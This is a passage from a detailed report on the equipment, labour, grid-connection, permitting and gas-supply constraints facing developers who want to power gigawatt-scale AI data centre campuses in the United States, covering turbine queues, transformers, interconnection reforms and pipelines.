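GE Vernova said in July that by December it would be mostly sold out through 2030 and would have sold more than half of its 2031 production. A buyer who signs at the end of 2026 can therefore expect delivery in 2031, though a few earlier slots may be left over or given up by other buyers. A year earlier, about 10 GW was still available for 2029, so the earliest widely available delivery date has slipped by about two years in one year.

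Published waits for turbines range from three to six years, mostly because they measure different things. Counting only firm orders gives about three years. Measuring how long ago the owners of newly delivered turbines placed their orders gives about the same, because those owners joined a shorter queue. A new buyer of a large GE Vernova turbine waits four or five years. Adding 18 months of site work brings the total above six years, which is the figure to compare with a campus schedule. Waits also vary by maker and model, and a company that has already reserved a place has completed most of its wait.

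GE Vernova can deliver quickly where demand is weak. In November 2026 it agreed to supply three wind turbines to a German utility, with deliveries from August 2027.

### Smaller generators that arrive sooner

A developer who cannot wait until 2031 can buy smaller machines. The table gives typical figures for a 1.2 GW plant, about the size the New Carlisle campus needs. Efficiency is the share of the gas's energy that leaves the plant as electricity.

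| Generator | Unit size | Efficiency | Units for 1.2 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle unit | about 640 MW | about 60% | 2 |
| Older turbine design | 90 MW | about 34% | 14 |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 36–42% | 20–40 |
| Reciprocating engine | 2.5–20 MW | 40–50% | 60–480 |
| Fuel cell | about 0.3 MW | 50–60% | about 4,000 |

Low efficiency is less of a problem for a data centre developer than for a power company. A year's electricity for a 1 GW campus takes about 35 million units of gas at 60% efficiency and about 61 million at 34% (a unit here is a million British thermal units, the usual measure in the United States). At $4 a unit, fuel for the less efficient plant costs roughly $100 million more a year. A power company competing on price could not accept that, but a developer with tens of billions of dollars of chips waiting probably can. Burning more gas does make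 the air permit harder to get.

Aeroderivative turbines are the usual choice for bridging power. In an example Strazik gave investors, an aeroderivative ships 24 months before a large turbine and takes six months to start up instead of 18, so it produces power three years earlier. If the 24-month gap holds for a large turbine due in 2031, the aeroderivative would arrive in 2029. But the queue for aeroderivatives is getting longer too. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova took orders for 61 of them, almost four times as many as it shipped. At that rate of shipment, those orders would take almost a year to deliver.

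GE Vernova has also returned to an older design. It planned to build an additional 2 GW of turbines a year at Belfort in France, or about 22 machines. Most would be a 90 MW model, of which it has already made more than 1,000. They burn more gas than current models but are reliable, and the factory needed no new investment to make them. The company sells these as bridging power as well, though they could run for decades.

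Reciprocating engines have had shorter waits than turbines. In January 2026, Caterpillar announced a 2 GW engine order for a West Virginia campus, with deliveries scheduled from September 2026 to August 2027. That is 8 to 19 months from the announcement, though the customer may have booked the engines earlier. An order of this size takes a large share of a factory's output, so the next buyer may wait longer. Caterpillar plans to double its capacity for large engines between 2024 and 2030. Engine makers can expand more easily than turbine makers because they don't need single-crystal blades, but they do need large engine blocks and crankshafts, which come from suppliers with their own queues.

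Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, said in 2025 that it had delivered a system to an Oracle data centre in 55 days. It planned to double its factory capacity from 1 GW to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. A single 1.2 GW campus would take more than half of a year's production even at the higher capacity, so the 55-day delivery doesn't show how long an order of that size would take. The cells wear out and need replacing after several years.

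The fuel cell GE Vernova is developing is unlikely to relieve the shortage soon. In December 2025 the company said large-scale production was 24 to 36 months away. By July 2026 it was building an automated production line, but it was still testing how long the cells last and did not expect to discuss sales with customers until 2027.

### Used turbines and new suppliers

A used turbine can be the fastest option because it is already built. Sellers include owners of closed power plants and companies whose projects fell through. The buyer has to take what is available, which may be a machine designed for another grid frequency or one close to its next overhaul. Older turbines often need new combustion parts to meet emission limits, and these come from the same busy factories as new turbines. There is no public count of the suitable machines that remain, and a dozen matching ones would be difficult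 to find.

ProEnergy, an American company, rebuilds engine cores from retired airliners such as the Boeing 747 into 48 MW generators. By late 2025 it had sold 21 for data centres, or about 1 GW in total. The supply of retired engines in good condition limits this business, and airlines also want these engines for spare parts.

Among new suppliers, Doosan Enerbility of South Korea has got furthest with large turbines. Its 380 MW machine is almost as large as the one in the PJM study. In October 2025 it agreed to supply two of them to an American technology company by the end of 2026, about 14 months later. Doosan has since passed Siemens Energy in the number of US gas turbine orders, according to ServerNews (*Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, 2026). Its early customers had short waits partly because it had few other orders, an advantage that disappears as more arrive.

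Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, plans to sell a 42 MW turbine based on its aircraft engine. It announced a first order for 1.21 GW in December 2025, with deliveries from 2027, and wants to make more than 4 GW a year by 2030. It has never mass-produced an engine, so relying on those dates would be a considerable risk for a developer.

Strazik told investors that GE Vernova can forecast the supply of large turbines for the next six years but finds it harder to predict how much smaller machines will add. For a campus planned now, the supply of smaller machines may matter more than any change in GE Vernova's output of large turbines, because small factories can change their output within a year or two.

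### Transformers and switchgear

A generator needs transformers and switchgear to deliver its power. A generator step-up transformer raises the voltage for transmission, and other transformers lower it at the campus. Switchgear contains the breakers that connect each circuit and disconnect it when there is a fault.

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put average US lead times in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers. That is about two and a half to nearly three years, longer than the two years Epoch AI had allowed. A buyer waiting until 2031 for a turbine can order the transformer in 2028 and have it in time, but for a developer whose engines arrive in 12 months, the transformer may well arrive last. Some off-grid campuses can avoid the largest transformers by distributing power at or near the voltage the engines produce.

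Large transformers are slow to make because each design is partly custom, workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, and the core needs a special grade of electrical steel that few companies make. Small components can also delay the whole unit. For example, a transformer cannot operate without its bushings, the insulated passages that carry high-voltage conductors through its metal tank.

GE Vernova agreed in October 2026 to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, a maker of bushings that already supplies it. Trench has about $5 billion of orders and framework agreements, some of which reach into the next decade. That is about four years of work at its current annual revenue of a little over €1 billion, but the estimate is rough because framework agreements don't always fix quantities. A new Trench plant in North Carolina should start making equipment for the highest-voltage American lines in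 late 2027. The purchase itself adds no factories, but it will give GE Vernova more control over a scarce part.

Foreign factories offer some relief. In the first half of 2026 GE Vernova took $800 million of American transformer orders that it will fill from plants around the world. It could do this because it had bought out its partner in Prolec, a large North American transformer business.

Switchgear production is easier to expand. GE Vernova shipped about 9,000 units of one common type in 2025 and planned 10,500 for 2026, a 17% increase, mainly by adding shifts and automation to existing factories. Customers still had about $5 billion of this equipment on order, enough to keep revenue growing for several years. Data centre customers placed more than $5 billion of orders with GE Vernova's electrical equipment division in the first half of 2026, over twice as much as in all of 2025.

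Solid-state transformers may eventually avoid part of the problem. They change voltage with power electronics and need much less copper and steel than conventional transformers. GE Vernova had built a 5 MW prototype by July 2026 and has since taken an order for a 6 MW outdoor version, ServerNews reports. A 1.2 GW campus would need at least 200 of the 6 MW units, so they will not replace conventional transformers at that scale for some time.

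### Solar panels and batteries

For solar panels, by contrast, factory capacity far exceeds demand. By 2025 the world's factories could make more than 1,000 GW of panels a year, with most of that capacity in China. Matching the annual consumption of a 1 GW campus would take 2.8 GW of panels, or about 4.7 million panels of 600 watts each. The world's factories could make that many in about a day.

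The American market is tighter because tariffs and import rules exclude many of the cheapest panels. American factories could assemble more than 50 GW of panels a year in 2025, so 2.8 GW is about three weeks of production. Many of those factories import their solar cells, so the same rules affect them. A developer can usually get panels within months of ordering, but the transformer for the solar farm's substation takes much longer. Panels convert about 21–23% of sunlight into electricity, and higher efficiency would mainly save land.

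Batteries are also available in quantity. A typical container holds about 5 megawatt-hours and returns 85–90% of the electricity put into it. A 1 GW campus that uses 700 MW on average needs about 9.8 gigawatt-hours to run for 14 hours without sun, or almost 2,000 containers. Factories can supply that many, and development, the electrical connection and construction take up most of the 20 months in the PJM battery schedule. But American buyers have relied heavily on Chinese cells, so a change in trade rules can delay delivery more than any shortage of factories.

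A campus with solar and batteries could therefore have its generating equipment years before a large turbine arrives. To keep running through several cloudy days in a row, it would still need far more batteries, or a gas plant that stands idle for most of the year. Engines suit this backup role fairly well because they start quickly and are available sooner than large turbines.

### Construction labour

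A turbine that arrives on time can sit in storage if the developer has no one to install it. For most large plants, developers hire an engineering, procurement and construction contractor, which designs the plant, buys much of the equipment and manages construction. Only a handful of American contractors can take on a large combined-cycle plant at a fixed price, and each has a limited number of experienced managers.

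Strazik said that how fast GE Vernova's turbine reservations turn into orders depends partly on how quickly customers can get commitments from contractors. He said some customers install aeroderivative turbines first to buy time while they secure contractors for the early 2030s, so faster turbine production would not help them much. Some of GE Vernova's customers were discussing whether contractors from Southeast Asia could build gas plants elsewhere in the world.

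The total number of construction workers in the United States is not the main difficulty. The EIA forecasts 13 GW of new capacity a year. If each plant takes three years to build, about 39 GW would be under construction at once, or around 30 large combined-cycle plants. If each employed 1,000 people at its peak and all of them peaked together, they would need 30,000 of the country's roughly eight million construction employees.

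But many of those workers have to be electricians or certified pipe welders, who take years to train. Data centres also need many electricians, so a developer building a campus and its power plant side by side has to draw on the same pool of workers for both. Solar farms and rows of engines need fewer of these specialists, because factories do more of the assembly. Associated Builders and Contractors, an American trade group, estimated that the construction industry needed to attract 349,000 additional workers in 2026. That figure covers everything from houses to bridges, and a trade group has reason to emphasise shortages.

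### Turbine and plant prices

Turbine prices have risen as the queue has grown. GE Vernova said in December 2025 that its reservations were priced higher on average than its existing orders. Orders in the first half of 2026 cost over 20% more per kilowatt than those in the last quarter of 2025. By October the company expected the average price for 2026 to be nearly 50% above the 2025 average, according to ServerNews. These figures imply that prices at the end of 2025 were already about a quarter above that year's average.

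Some of the increase comes from a change in what customers bought. Aeroderivatives cost more per kilowatt than large turbines, and they made up a larger share of GE Vernova's sales in spring 2026. More orders also included the steam equipment for a combined-cycle plant. The price of an identical turbine has therefore risen by less than 50%.

The price of whole plants has risen more. NextEra's chief executive said in March 2025 that a combined-cycle plant like one the company built for $785 per kilowatt in 2022 would now cost $2,400 per kilowatt. In October 2025, Utility Dive reported an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt for American gas turbine orders, which is plausible for a finished plant but far too high for a turbine alone. Both recent figures are well above the $900 per kilowatt that Epoch AI used in 2024.

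Turbine prices can explain only part of this increase. If a turbine's price had doubled from $300 to $600 per kilowatt, that would account for $300 of the roughly $1,600 increase. The rest would have to come from labour, transformers, steam equipment, finance and the larger margins contractors want for taking on the risk of delay. Even at $2,500 per kilowatt, the plant capacity needed to power an H100 costs only about 14% as much as the chip, so developers can still afford it.

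Plant prices will probably keep rising for several years even if turbine prices level off. A plant that opens in 2027 contains a turbine bought before most of the increase, and turbines ordered at 2026 prices will not start running until the early 2030s. Batteries have become cheaper while turbine prices have risen. BloombergNEF, a research firm, put the global average price of a complete storage system at $117 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, 31% less than the year before.

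## Grid records: connection queues and transmission lines

A developer who has bought turbines or solar panels still has to connect them to the grid, unless the campus is off-grid. The grid operator first studies every new plant and large new customer, and the local utility may then have to strengthen nearby lines. Epoch AI put the average wait to connect a new plant at five years. The US records behind such figures cover more than 36,000 connection requests, most of which developers have withdrawn.

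### Why plants and campuses need a grid study

Electricity divides among all the lines between two points, with more flowing through those with lower resistance, so grid operators can't simply choose which line it takes. Suppose a 1,200 MW plant supplies a city over two lines, and one has twice the resistance of the other. The lower-resistance line carries 800 MW and the other 400 MW. If the lower-resistance line has room for only 600 MW, it overloads, however much room the other has. The grid must also survive the sudden loss of any one line, and if the lower-resistance line failed, the other would have to carry all 1,200 MW. A data centre campus creates the same problem by drawing power through lines that may already be full.

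Engineers also study sudden changes. A new plant adds to the current that flows into a short circuit, and older breakers may not be able to interrupt it. A data centre campus can also disconnect from the grid instantly. On 22 July 2026, after a routine fault on PJM's grid, data centres using nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators, the largest event of its kind in PJM's history, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026).

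A campus still needs a study even if its power plant is built beside it. If the campus relies on the grid for backup, the grid must be able to supply all 1,200 MW moments after the plant fails.

### One request from application to first power

A developer who wants to connect a 1.2 GW gas plant names a substation, supplies technical data on the generators and pays a deposit. These steps are similar across the country, according to *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), Berkeley Lab's annual study of the queues. Under 2023 rules from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most long-distance transmission, the developer must already control 90% of the site.

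The operator then runs a system impact study. Engineers add the plant to a computer model of the grid at peak demand, remove one line or transformer at a time, and list everything that overloads. The utility proposes upgrades, such as heavier wires or another transformer, and estimates their cost. The developer can then withdraw or pay to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

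If the developer continues, a facilities study sets out the physical design and gives a firmer price. The two sides then sign an interconnection agreement, which sets out who builds and pays for what. The utility orders equipment and schedules the work, sometimes waiting for a season of low demand when it can safely switch off a line. Once the connection is live, the plant can deliver its first power during testing, though it may have to limit its output until upgrades farther away on the grid are ready.

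The cost of grid work can change a lot during review. For an ammonia plant in Texas, the utility proposed a $74 million grid project, but the grid operator reviewed it and recommended one costing $161.1 million (ERCOT, 2026). Solar projects have paid an average of $243 per kilowatt for their connections, according to PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues*. At that rate, connecting the 2.8 GW of solar that matches a 1 GW campus would cost about $680 million.

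When one developer withdraws, the upgrade costs for the others can change. Three equal plants that together need a $90 million upgrade would each pay $30 million. If one withdraws and the line would still overload, the other two owe $45 million each. If a second then withdraws because of the higher bill, the third may owe the full $90 million, or nothing if the line can carry one plant's output without the upgrade. Engineers have to rerun the study after each withdrawal to see whether the upgrade is still needed. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running.

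Late withdrawals do the most damage because more studies depend on the project by then. Among the 2024 withdrawals whose stage Rand and colleagues knew, more than a third came during or after the facilities study.

### What the national records show

At the end of 2025, 2,061 GW of generation and storage was waiting to connect, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the latest edition of Berkeley Lab's study, published in July 2026. That is over one and a half times the capacity of all existing US power plants, but 10% less than a year earlier and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. The median project took well over three years to go from request to signed agreement, and more than five years to reach operation.

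Most of this capacity will never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. Even when developers have signed an agreement, they withdraw more than 40% of the capacity it covers.

| | Gas | Solar | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the end of 2025 | 253 GW | 773 GW | 749 GW |
| Change during 2025 | +86% | −19% | −16% |
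| Share with a draft or signed agreement | 18% | 32% | 22% |
| Share of capacity requested in 2000–2019 that was running by the end of 2024 | 17% | 9% | 5% |

The last row comes from the previous edition. Gas has the best record of the three, though the gap may narrow because 17% of the solar capacity from those years was still waiting. 30% of gas requests succeeded, but they made up only 17% of the gas capacity requested, so large gas plants fail more often than small ones. Recent gas and battery projects have got through the studies faster than wind and solar projects.

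Renewable and battery projects still made up 83% of the queue in June 2026, but their share had fallen for the second year in a row. S&P Global (2026) attributes the fall to a surge in proposals for gas plants and to a July 2025 budget law that set an earlier end date for renewable energy tax credits.

Regions differ just as much. In Texas, 22% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024, compared with 9% in California and 8% in New York. Texas projects that made requests since 2010 took about 23 months on average to reach an agreement, a year less than projects elsewhere. FERC has almost no authority over the main Texas grid, and the grid's operator, ERCOT, follows different rules.

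Projects that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 for those that opened in 2025, according to *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks the queues and supplies data to Berkeley Lab. Six months is a short period, and the inclusion of a few more Texas projects could account for some of the improvement. By June the queue had shrunk to 1,919 GW, but the gas capacity in it had grown again to 305 GW.

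### What the medians leave out

The five-year median covers only completed projects. It leaves out those that withdrew, some after years of waiting, and those still in the queue, which include many of the slowest. Of the capacity that entered the queue in 2000–2020, nearly six gigawatts had withdrawn by the end of 2025 for every gigawatt that was running.

Connection queue records can understate how long projects waited. PJM, for example, stopped reviewing new applications in 2022 to clear its backlog and did not start again until 2026. It then required developers who had applied in the meantime to reapply as new projects. If the records count from the second application, they leave out up to four years of waiting.

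Rand and colleagues had both dates for only 72% of completed projects. Their recent samples included no projects from MISO, and 55% of the projects completed in 2024 were in Texas. The national median therefore probably understates the wait in most other regions.

Some of the delay has little to do with the grid. The median time from agreement to operation grew from 19 months for projects completed in 2015 to 35 months for those completed in 2024. In California, solar projects typically took more than four years after signing, largely because developers were still looking for buyers or waiting for permits or new transmission lines. An AI company that needs the power itself does not have to find a buyer, so it could save some of this time.

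The medians are of little use for estimating how long very large plants take. Plants of 200 MW or more took a median of 56 months from request to operation, compared with 18 months for those under 5 MW, but 200 MW is only a sixth of what New Carlisle needs. The study also excludes plants on the customer's side of the meter, so it doesn't measure how long on-site power takes.

### The separate queue for large customers

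A campus that wants grid power makes its own request, usually to the local utility. In Texas, ERCOT keeps a combined list of these requests. They totalled 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that they had reached 438 GW by late May 2026. That is about five times the Texas grid's record demand.

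Very little of this is running. In March 2026, ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW to start drawing power, and the customers' peak use was 3.9 GW, according to lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's figures. Comparing the power in use with the total requested makes the success rate look worse than it is, because developers filed most of the requests in the previous 18 months and a campus can take two years to build. Some approved campuses were probably still installing computers.

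Even so, nobody expects all 438 GW to materialise. Until the rules changed in 2026, a company could join the Texas queue by filling out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. Land with an approved grid connection is worth far more than land without one, so speculators had good reason to apply before they had a customer or finance.

Duplicate requests inflate the total further. If an AI company wants a 1 GW campus, four developers may compete to build it, and each may apply at four sites. The queue then shows 16 GW of demand when only 1 GW is real. The utility cannot easily tell which request will succeed, and if it upgrades the grid for the wrong one, its other customers may have to pay for the upgrade.

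PJM has no queue for large customers. Utilities forecast new demand, and PJM checks the forecasts and uses them to plan. For the 2027 forecast, utilities had to ask customers whether they had made duplicate requests elsewhere, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Demand forecast for the next few years now needs a firm commitment, such as a contract for electric service.

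In 2025 PJM forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 GW, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Later forecasts may be lower. Howland reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026) that PJM's planned purchase of 6,800 MW of new capacity as a backstop for data centre demand could shrink to 630 MW because utilities have cut their forecasts. The purchase covers the gap between supply and demand, so even a modest cut in forecast demand can remove most of it.

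### Short connections and long regional lines

A campus or plant beside a large substation may need only a few miles of new line. One utility can usually build it, often needing only one main permit and dealing with a handful of landowners. This typically takes one to three years, and transformers or breakers may take longer to arrive than the line takes to build. But a short line is enough only if the grid behind the substation has spare capacity.

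A data centre campus may depend on a new long regional transmission line. The grid operator first has to show that the region needs the line, and regulators decide which customers will pay for it. The developer then chooses a route, completes environmental reviews and applies for approval in each state. After that, it has to reach agreements with hundreds of landowners or take those who refuse to court. Epoch AI allowed roughly ten years for the whole process, of which construction usually takes only two to four.

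Disputes over the route can add years. MISO approved a 102-mile line between Iowa and Wisconsin in 2011, but it did not fully open until 2024, after lawsuits over its path through a wildlife refuge on the Mississippi. In Maryland, landowners refused to let surveyors onto their property for a 67-mile line that PJM wanted by 2027, and the developer took them to court in 2025. Many objected that the line would mainly serve data centres in Virginia.

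The New England Clean Energy Connect transmission line brings up to 1,200 MW of Canadian hydropower through Maine, about as much as New Carlisle needs. Massachusetts utilities chose the project in 2018. Maine voters tried to block it in 2021, after construction had started, and work resumed in 2023 after a court case. NYSRC (2026), a February report to New York's reliability council, lists the line as complete. It notes that the line stopped delivering hydropower during an Arctic storm, so a finished line does not guarantee firm power.

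The United States has built few such lines in recent years. The consultancy Grid Strategies counted an average of 1,700 miles a year of new high-voltage line (345 kilovolts or more) between 2010 and 2014, but only 55 miles in 2023 and 322 in 2024. Utilities still spent heavily on transmission, but much of the money went on local projects and replacing old equipment.

Texas has built long lines faster. In 2008 it approved a plan to connect its windy western plains to its cities, and utilities had finished about 3,600 miles of line by early 2014. The plan had two advantages that lines crossing several states lack: one state regulator could approve all of it, and all customers on the Texas grid shared the cost of about $7 billion.

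The other main dispute is over who should pay. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative that buys transmission service from PJM, told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth in Virginia, mostly from data centres, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across the region. That is $1,200 per kilowatt, or about $2,000 for each H100 chip with its share of servers and cooling. Since the chip costs about $30,000, AI companies could afford to pay, but under current rules other customers may bear much of the cost. Buckeye has an interest in the outcome because its members would be among those customers.

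### Group studies, fast tracks and auctions

Grid operators used to study most plants one at a time, in the order they applied. FERC's 2023 rules require most operators to study plants in groups, split the cost of upgrades among the plants in each group, and charge larger deposits. A withdrawal then has less effect on the other plants, and speculative projects cost more to keep in the queue.

Developers are giving up on projects sooner. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months for those that withdrew in 2024. California's queue fell from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). A shorter queue does not itself add power, but the volume of agreements signed in 2025 was a record in California, Texas, MISO and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains.

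The first group under PJM's new system has 715 projects with more than 200 GW of capacity, and PJM expects to study them in one to two years, according to its *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). They could therefore have agreements between August 2027 and August 2028. If they then take 35 months to open, like the projects completed in 2024, they will start between mid-2030 and mid-2031. A large turbine ordered at the end of 2026 would not run until 2032 or later, so a large gas plant in this group would now wait longer for its turbine than for its grid connection. Engines and solar panels arrive much sooner, so projects that use them would still wait longer for the grid.

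In November 2026, PJM asked FERC to let it study plants and large customers together and finish in about a year, as PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) explains. An outline of the plan in Bielak's *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework* (2026) has three stages:

- three months of quick studies, in three to five rounds, with each developer putting more money at risk to stay in until it covers the full estimated cost of its upgrades
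- eight months of detailed study
- one month to complete the agreement

This should deter speculators more than a fixed fee. In SPP, for example, a large customer pays a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 study deposit, which is tiny compared with the value of a campus worth tens of billions of dollars. But the plan shortens only the study, so if upgrades take three years, cutting the study from two years to one reduces the total from five years to four.

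Some large buyers of electricity oppose the plan. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues on behalf of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association that a combined queue would delay both plants and customers. This could happen if a campus's withdrawal forced PJM to restudy plants it would otherwise study separately. PJM has asked for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

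Fast tracks let selected projects skip the main queue. In 2025 PJM chose 51 projects, totalling 11.8 GW, for a one-off fast track, and most were expansions of existing plants. It now has a second fast track for up to ten large projects a year (PJM, 2026). SPP has a separate process for plants that serve only a large customer no more than two substations away, which suits an AI campus. A fast track can shorten the study, but the chosen projects may use up spare grid capacity that others were waiting for.

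Operators choose fast-track projects by scoring them or applying eligibility rules. Works in Progress proposes an annual auction instead, in which the highest bidders would get a faster study. Developers know things that a scoring system misses, such as whether the neighbours object, so those with weak projects would bid less. An auction would probably favour AI companies, which can outbid almost anyone, but that might be unpopular with the utilities and households they outbid. It also would not speed up the upgrades.

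### Connecting before the upgrades are finished

Texas avoids much of the wait with an approach called connect and manage. A new plant needs a local connection but does not have to wait for upgrades across the wider grid. If a line can't carry all the power, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, orders plants to reduce their output. According to a document from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, this approach saves about two years. The document also describes a bill that would require other regions to offer something similar.

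Other regions already let plants connect without a guarantee that the grid can carry their output at busy times. Rand and colleagues found that these projects took an average of 35 months to reach a connection agreement, compared with 36 months for projects with the guarantee. Giving up the guarantee therefore does little by itself to shorten the connection studies. Works in Progress reports that most developers outside Texas choose the guarantee because they would otherwise lose payments for being available at peak times.

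Connect and manage works less well for a campus that needs firm power from a distant plant, because ERCOT may curtail the plant when the lines are full. Under this approach, some of the cost of a weak grid also comes from lost output instead of spending on upgrades.

Campuses can get early connections too. In June 2026 FERC approved an SPP service that lets a large customer draw power when the grid has spare capacity, for up to seven years, while it arranges permanent supply. The customer must accept curtailment. SPP also limits how fast large customers can change their demand, normally to 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a 1 GW campus would need 50 minutes to go from zero to full power, and one whose computers start and stop together might need batteries to stay within the limit.

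### New rules for large customers and plants beside them

FERC has addressed campuses beside power plants separately from those that rely on the wider grid. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to create three new services for customers that share a connection with a plant. One provides power, subject to curtailment, until upgrades are complete. The other two let a customer buy a limited amount of grid power, one firm and the other subject to curtailment. For example, a 1.2 GW campus with a 1 GW plant could buy 200 MW of firm service, but would have to cut its demand to 200 MW if its plant failed.

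If an AI company uses these services to take over an existing plant's output, the plant cannot start supplying the campus until any necessary upgrades, protective equipment and meters are in service, according to PJM (2026).

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for other large customers. The orders cover sites that use more than 50 MW and connect at more than 69 kilovolts (Wilson and Li, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, 2026). Separate orders were probably quicker than a national rule, which would have taken two to five years, according to American Action Forum's *FERC data center orders accelerate grid connection*. Five operators filed proposals in November (Patel, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, 2026).

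Many campuses will not benefit directly from the orders. Of the three largest, only New Carlisle is in one of the six regions that the orders cover. Stargate Abilene is on the Texas grid, and Colossus 2 gets its grid power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which is outside all six.

FERC's authority also has limits. PJM wanted the power to cut back supply to large customers that had not arranged enough new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). For now, a campus in PJM does not have to bring its own power plant, though a state or utility might require one.

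Texas has also changed its rules. A 2025 law, SB6, requires large customers to pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. In June 2026 the state also approved a system for studying large customers in batches and dividing available grid capacity among them, but there are no results yet. ERCOT (2026) says it is the first US grid operator to take this approach.

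SB6 also covers data centres beside existing plants. The developer Crusoe wanted to put two 260 MW data centres beside a 265.5 MW wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. Regulators approved both but required them to stop drawing power within 30 minutes in a grid emergency. Crusoe objected that this would cut demand by about twice the wind farm's maximum output. The regulators replied that curtailing only one data centre would not free the wind farm's output for the grid, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. They issued the final order for the second data centre in July 2026.

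## Gas supply, permits and local opposition

An off-grid campus avoids the wait for a grid connection, but its gas plant still needs a pipeline and an air permit, and a solar farm needs thousands of acres. Residents can oppose both kinds of project in court or before the county commission. A developer can deal with most of these issues while waiting for a turbine to be delivered. Developers who buy engines, fuel cells or solar panels have less time, because the equipment may arrive before the gas supply or the permit is in place.

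### How much gas a 1 GW plant burns

A plant's heat rate is the fuel energy it uses for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. In American units,

gas per day = output in kilowatts × 24 hours × heat rate ÷ energy in a cubic foot of gas.

A large combined-cycle plant burns about 0.15 billion cubic feet of gas a day for each gigawatt of capacity when running at full output. This assumes that it uses about 6,300 British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour and that a cubic foot of pipeline gas contains about 1,037 Btu. The advertised efficiency of 60% implies only 5,700 Btu per kilowatt-hour, because manufacturers don't count the heat that escapes in water vapour. Gas companies charge for that heat, which is about a tenth of the total.

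| Generator | Heat rate (Btu per kilowatt-hour) | Gas for 1 GW at full output (billion cubic feet a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle unit | 6,300 | 0.15 |
| Fuel cell | 6,300–7,600 | 0.15–0.18 |
| Reciprocating engine | 7,600–9,500 | 0.18–0.22 |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 9,000–10,500 | 0.21–0.24 |
| Older turbine design | 11,100 | 0.26 |

The generators that arrive soonest mostly need more gas for the same output, so a campus running on aeroderivatives needs about 50% more pipeline capacity than one running on combined-cycle units. NCEA assumes 10 billion cubic feet of gas a day for 55 GW of data centres, or 0.18 billion cubic feet a day per gigawatt, which would be consistent with a mix of the two.

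### A short spur or a new interstate line

The quickest way to get gas is a spur, a short branch from an existing pipeline. If the spur stays within one state, it usually needs only state and local approval. FERC, which approves interstate gas pipelines, proposed an easier approval process for them in October 2026 (Howland, 2026, *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*).

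A spur is enough only if the main pipeline has room. Heating companies and older power plants hold firm contracts for much of the existing capacity, and in a cold spell they get their gas first. If the pipeline is full, its owner has to add compressors or build a new line.

A new interstate gas pipeline needs a FERC certificate, which also lets the company take land in return for payment. The company usually spends a year or two signing up customers, surveying the route and going through environmental review. Construction is fairly quick after that. FERC approved Boardwalk's 111-mile line across Mississippi on 10 September 2026. Marcellus Drilling News' *FERC Approves $1.1B Boardwalk Pipe to Flow M-U Gas to Southeast* (2026) gives a December construction start and first gas as early as April 2028, which is 16 months after construction starts and 19 months after approval. Length affects construction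 time less than one might expect, because crews can work on several stretches at once. NCEA allows 12 to 18 months to build 500 miles, excluding permits.

A new pipeline takes three to four years, including the early work. A large turbine ordered now won't arrive until 2031, so the pipeline need not delay the plant if work on it starts when the turbine is ordered.

FERC approved two large Kinder Morgan pipeline projects in the Southeast on 31 July 2026. Together they would include about 500 miles of pipe, cost $5.2 billion and add roughly 3.8 billion cubic feet a day of capacity, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *FERC Green-Lights $5.2B Kinder Morgan Southeast Gas Push* (2026). That could supply at most 25 GW of combined-cycle plants, and less if some of the gas flows through both projects. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *FERC ignores statutory obligation to public, authorizes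 500 miles of unnecessary pipelines* (2026) argues that the region does not need the pipelines and describes legal challenges to the approvals.

Lawsuits can delay a pipeline by years. FERC approved the 303-mile Mountain Valley Pipeline through West Virginia and Virginia in 2017, but courts repeatedly threw out its other permits. It opened in 2024, after Congress ordered agencies to approve the remaining permits.

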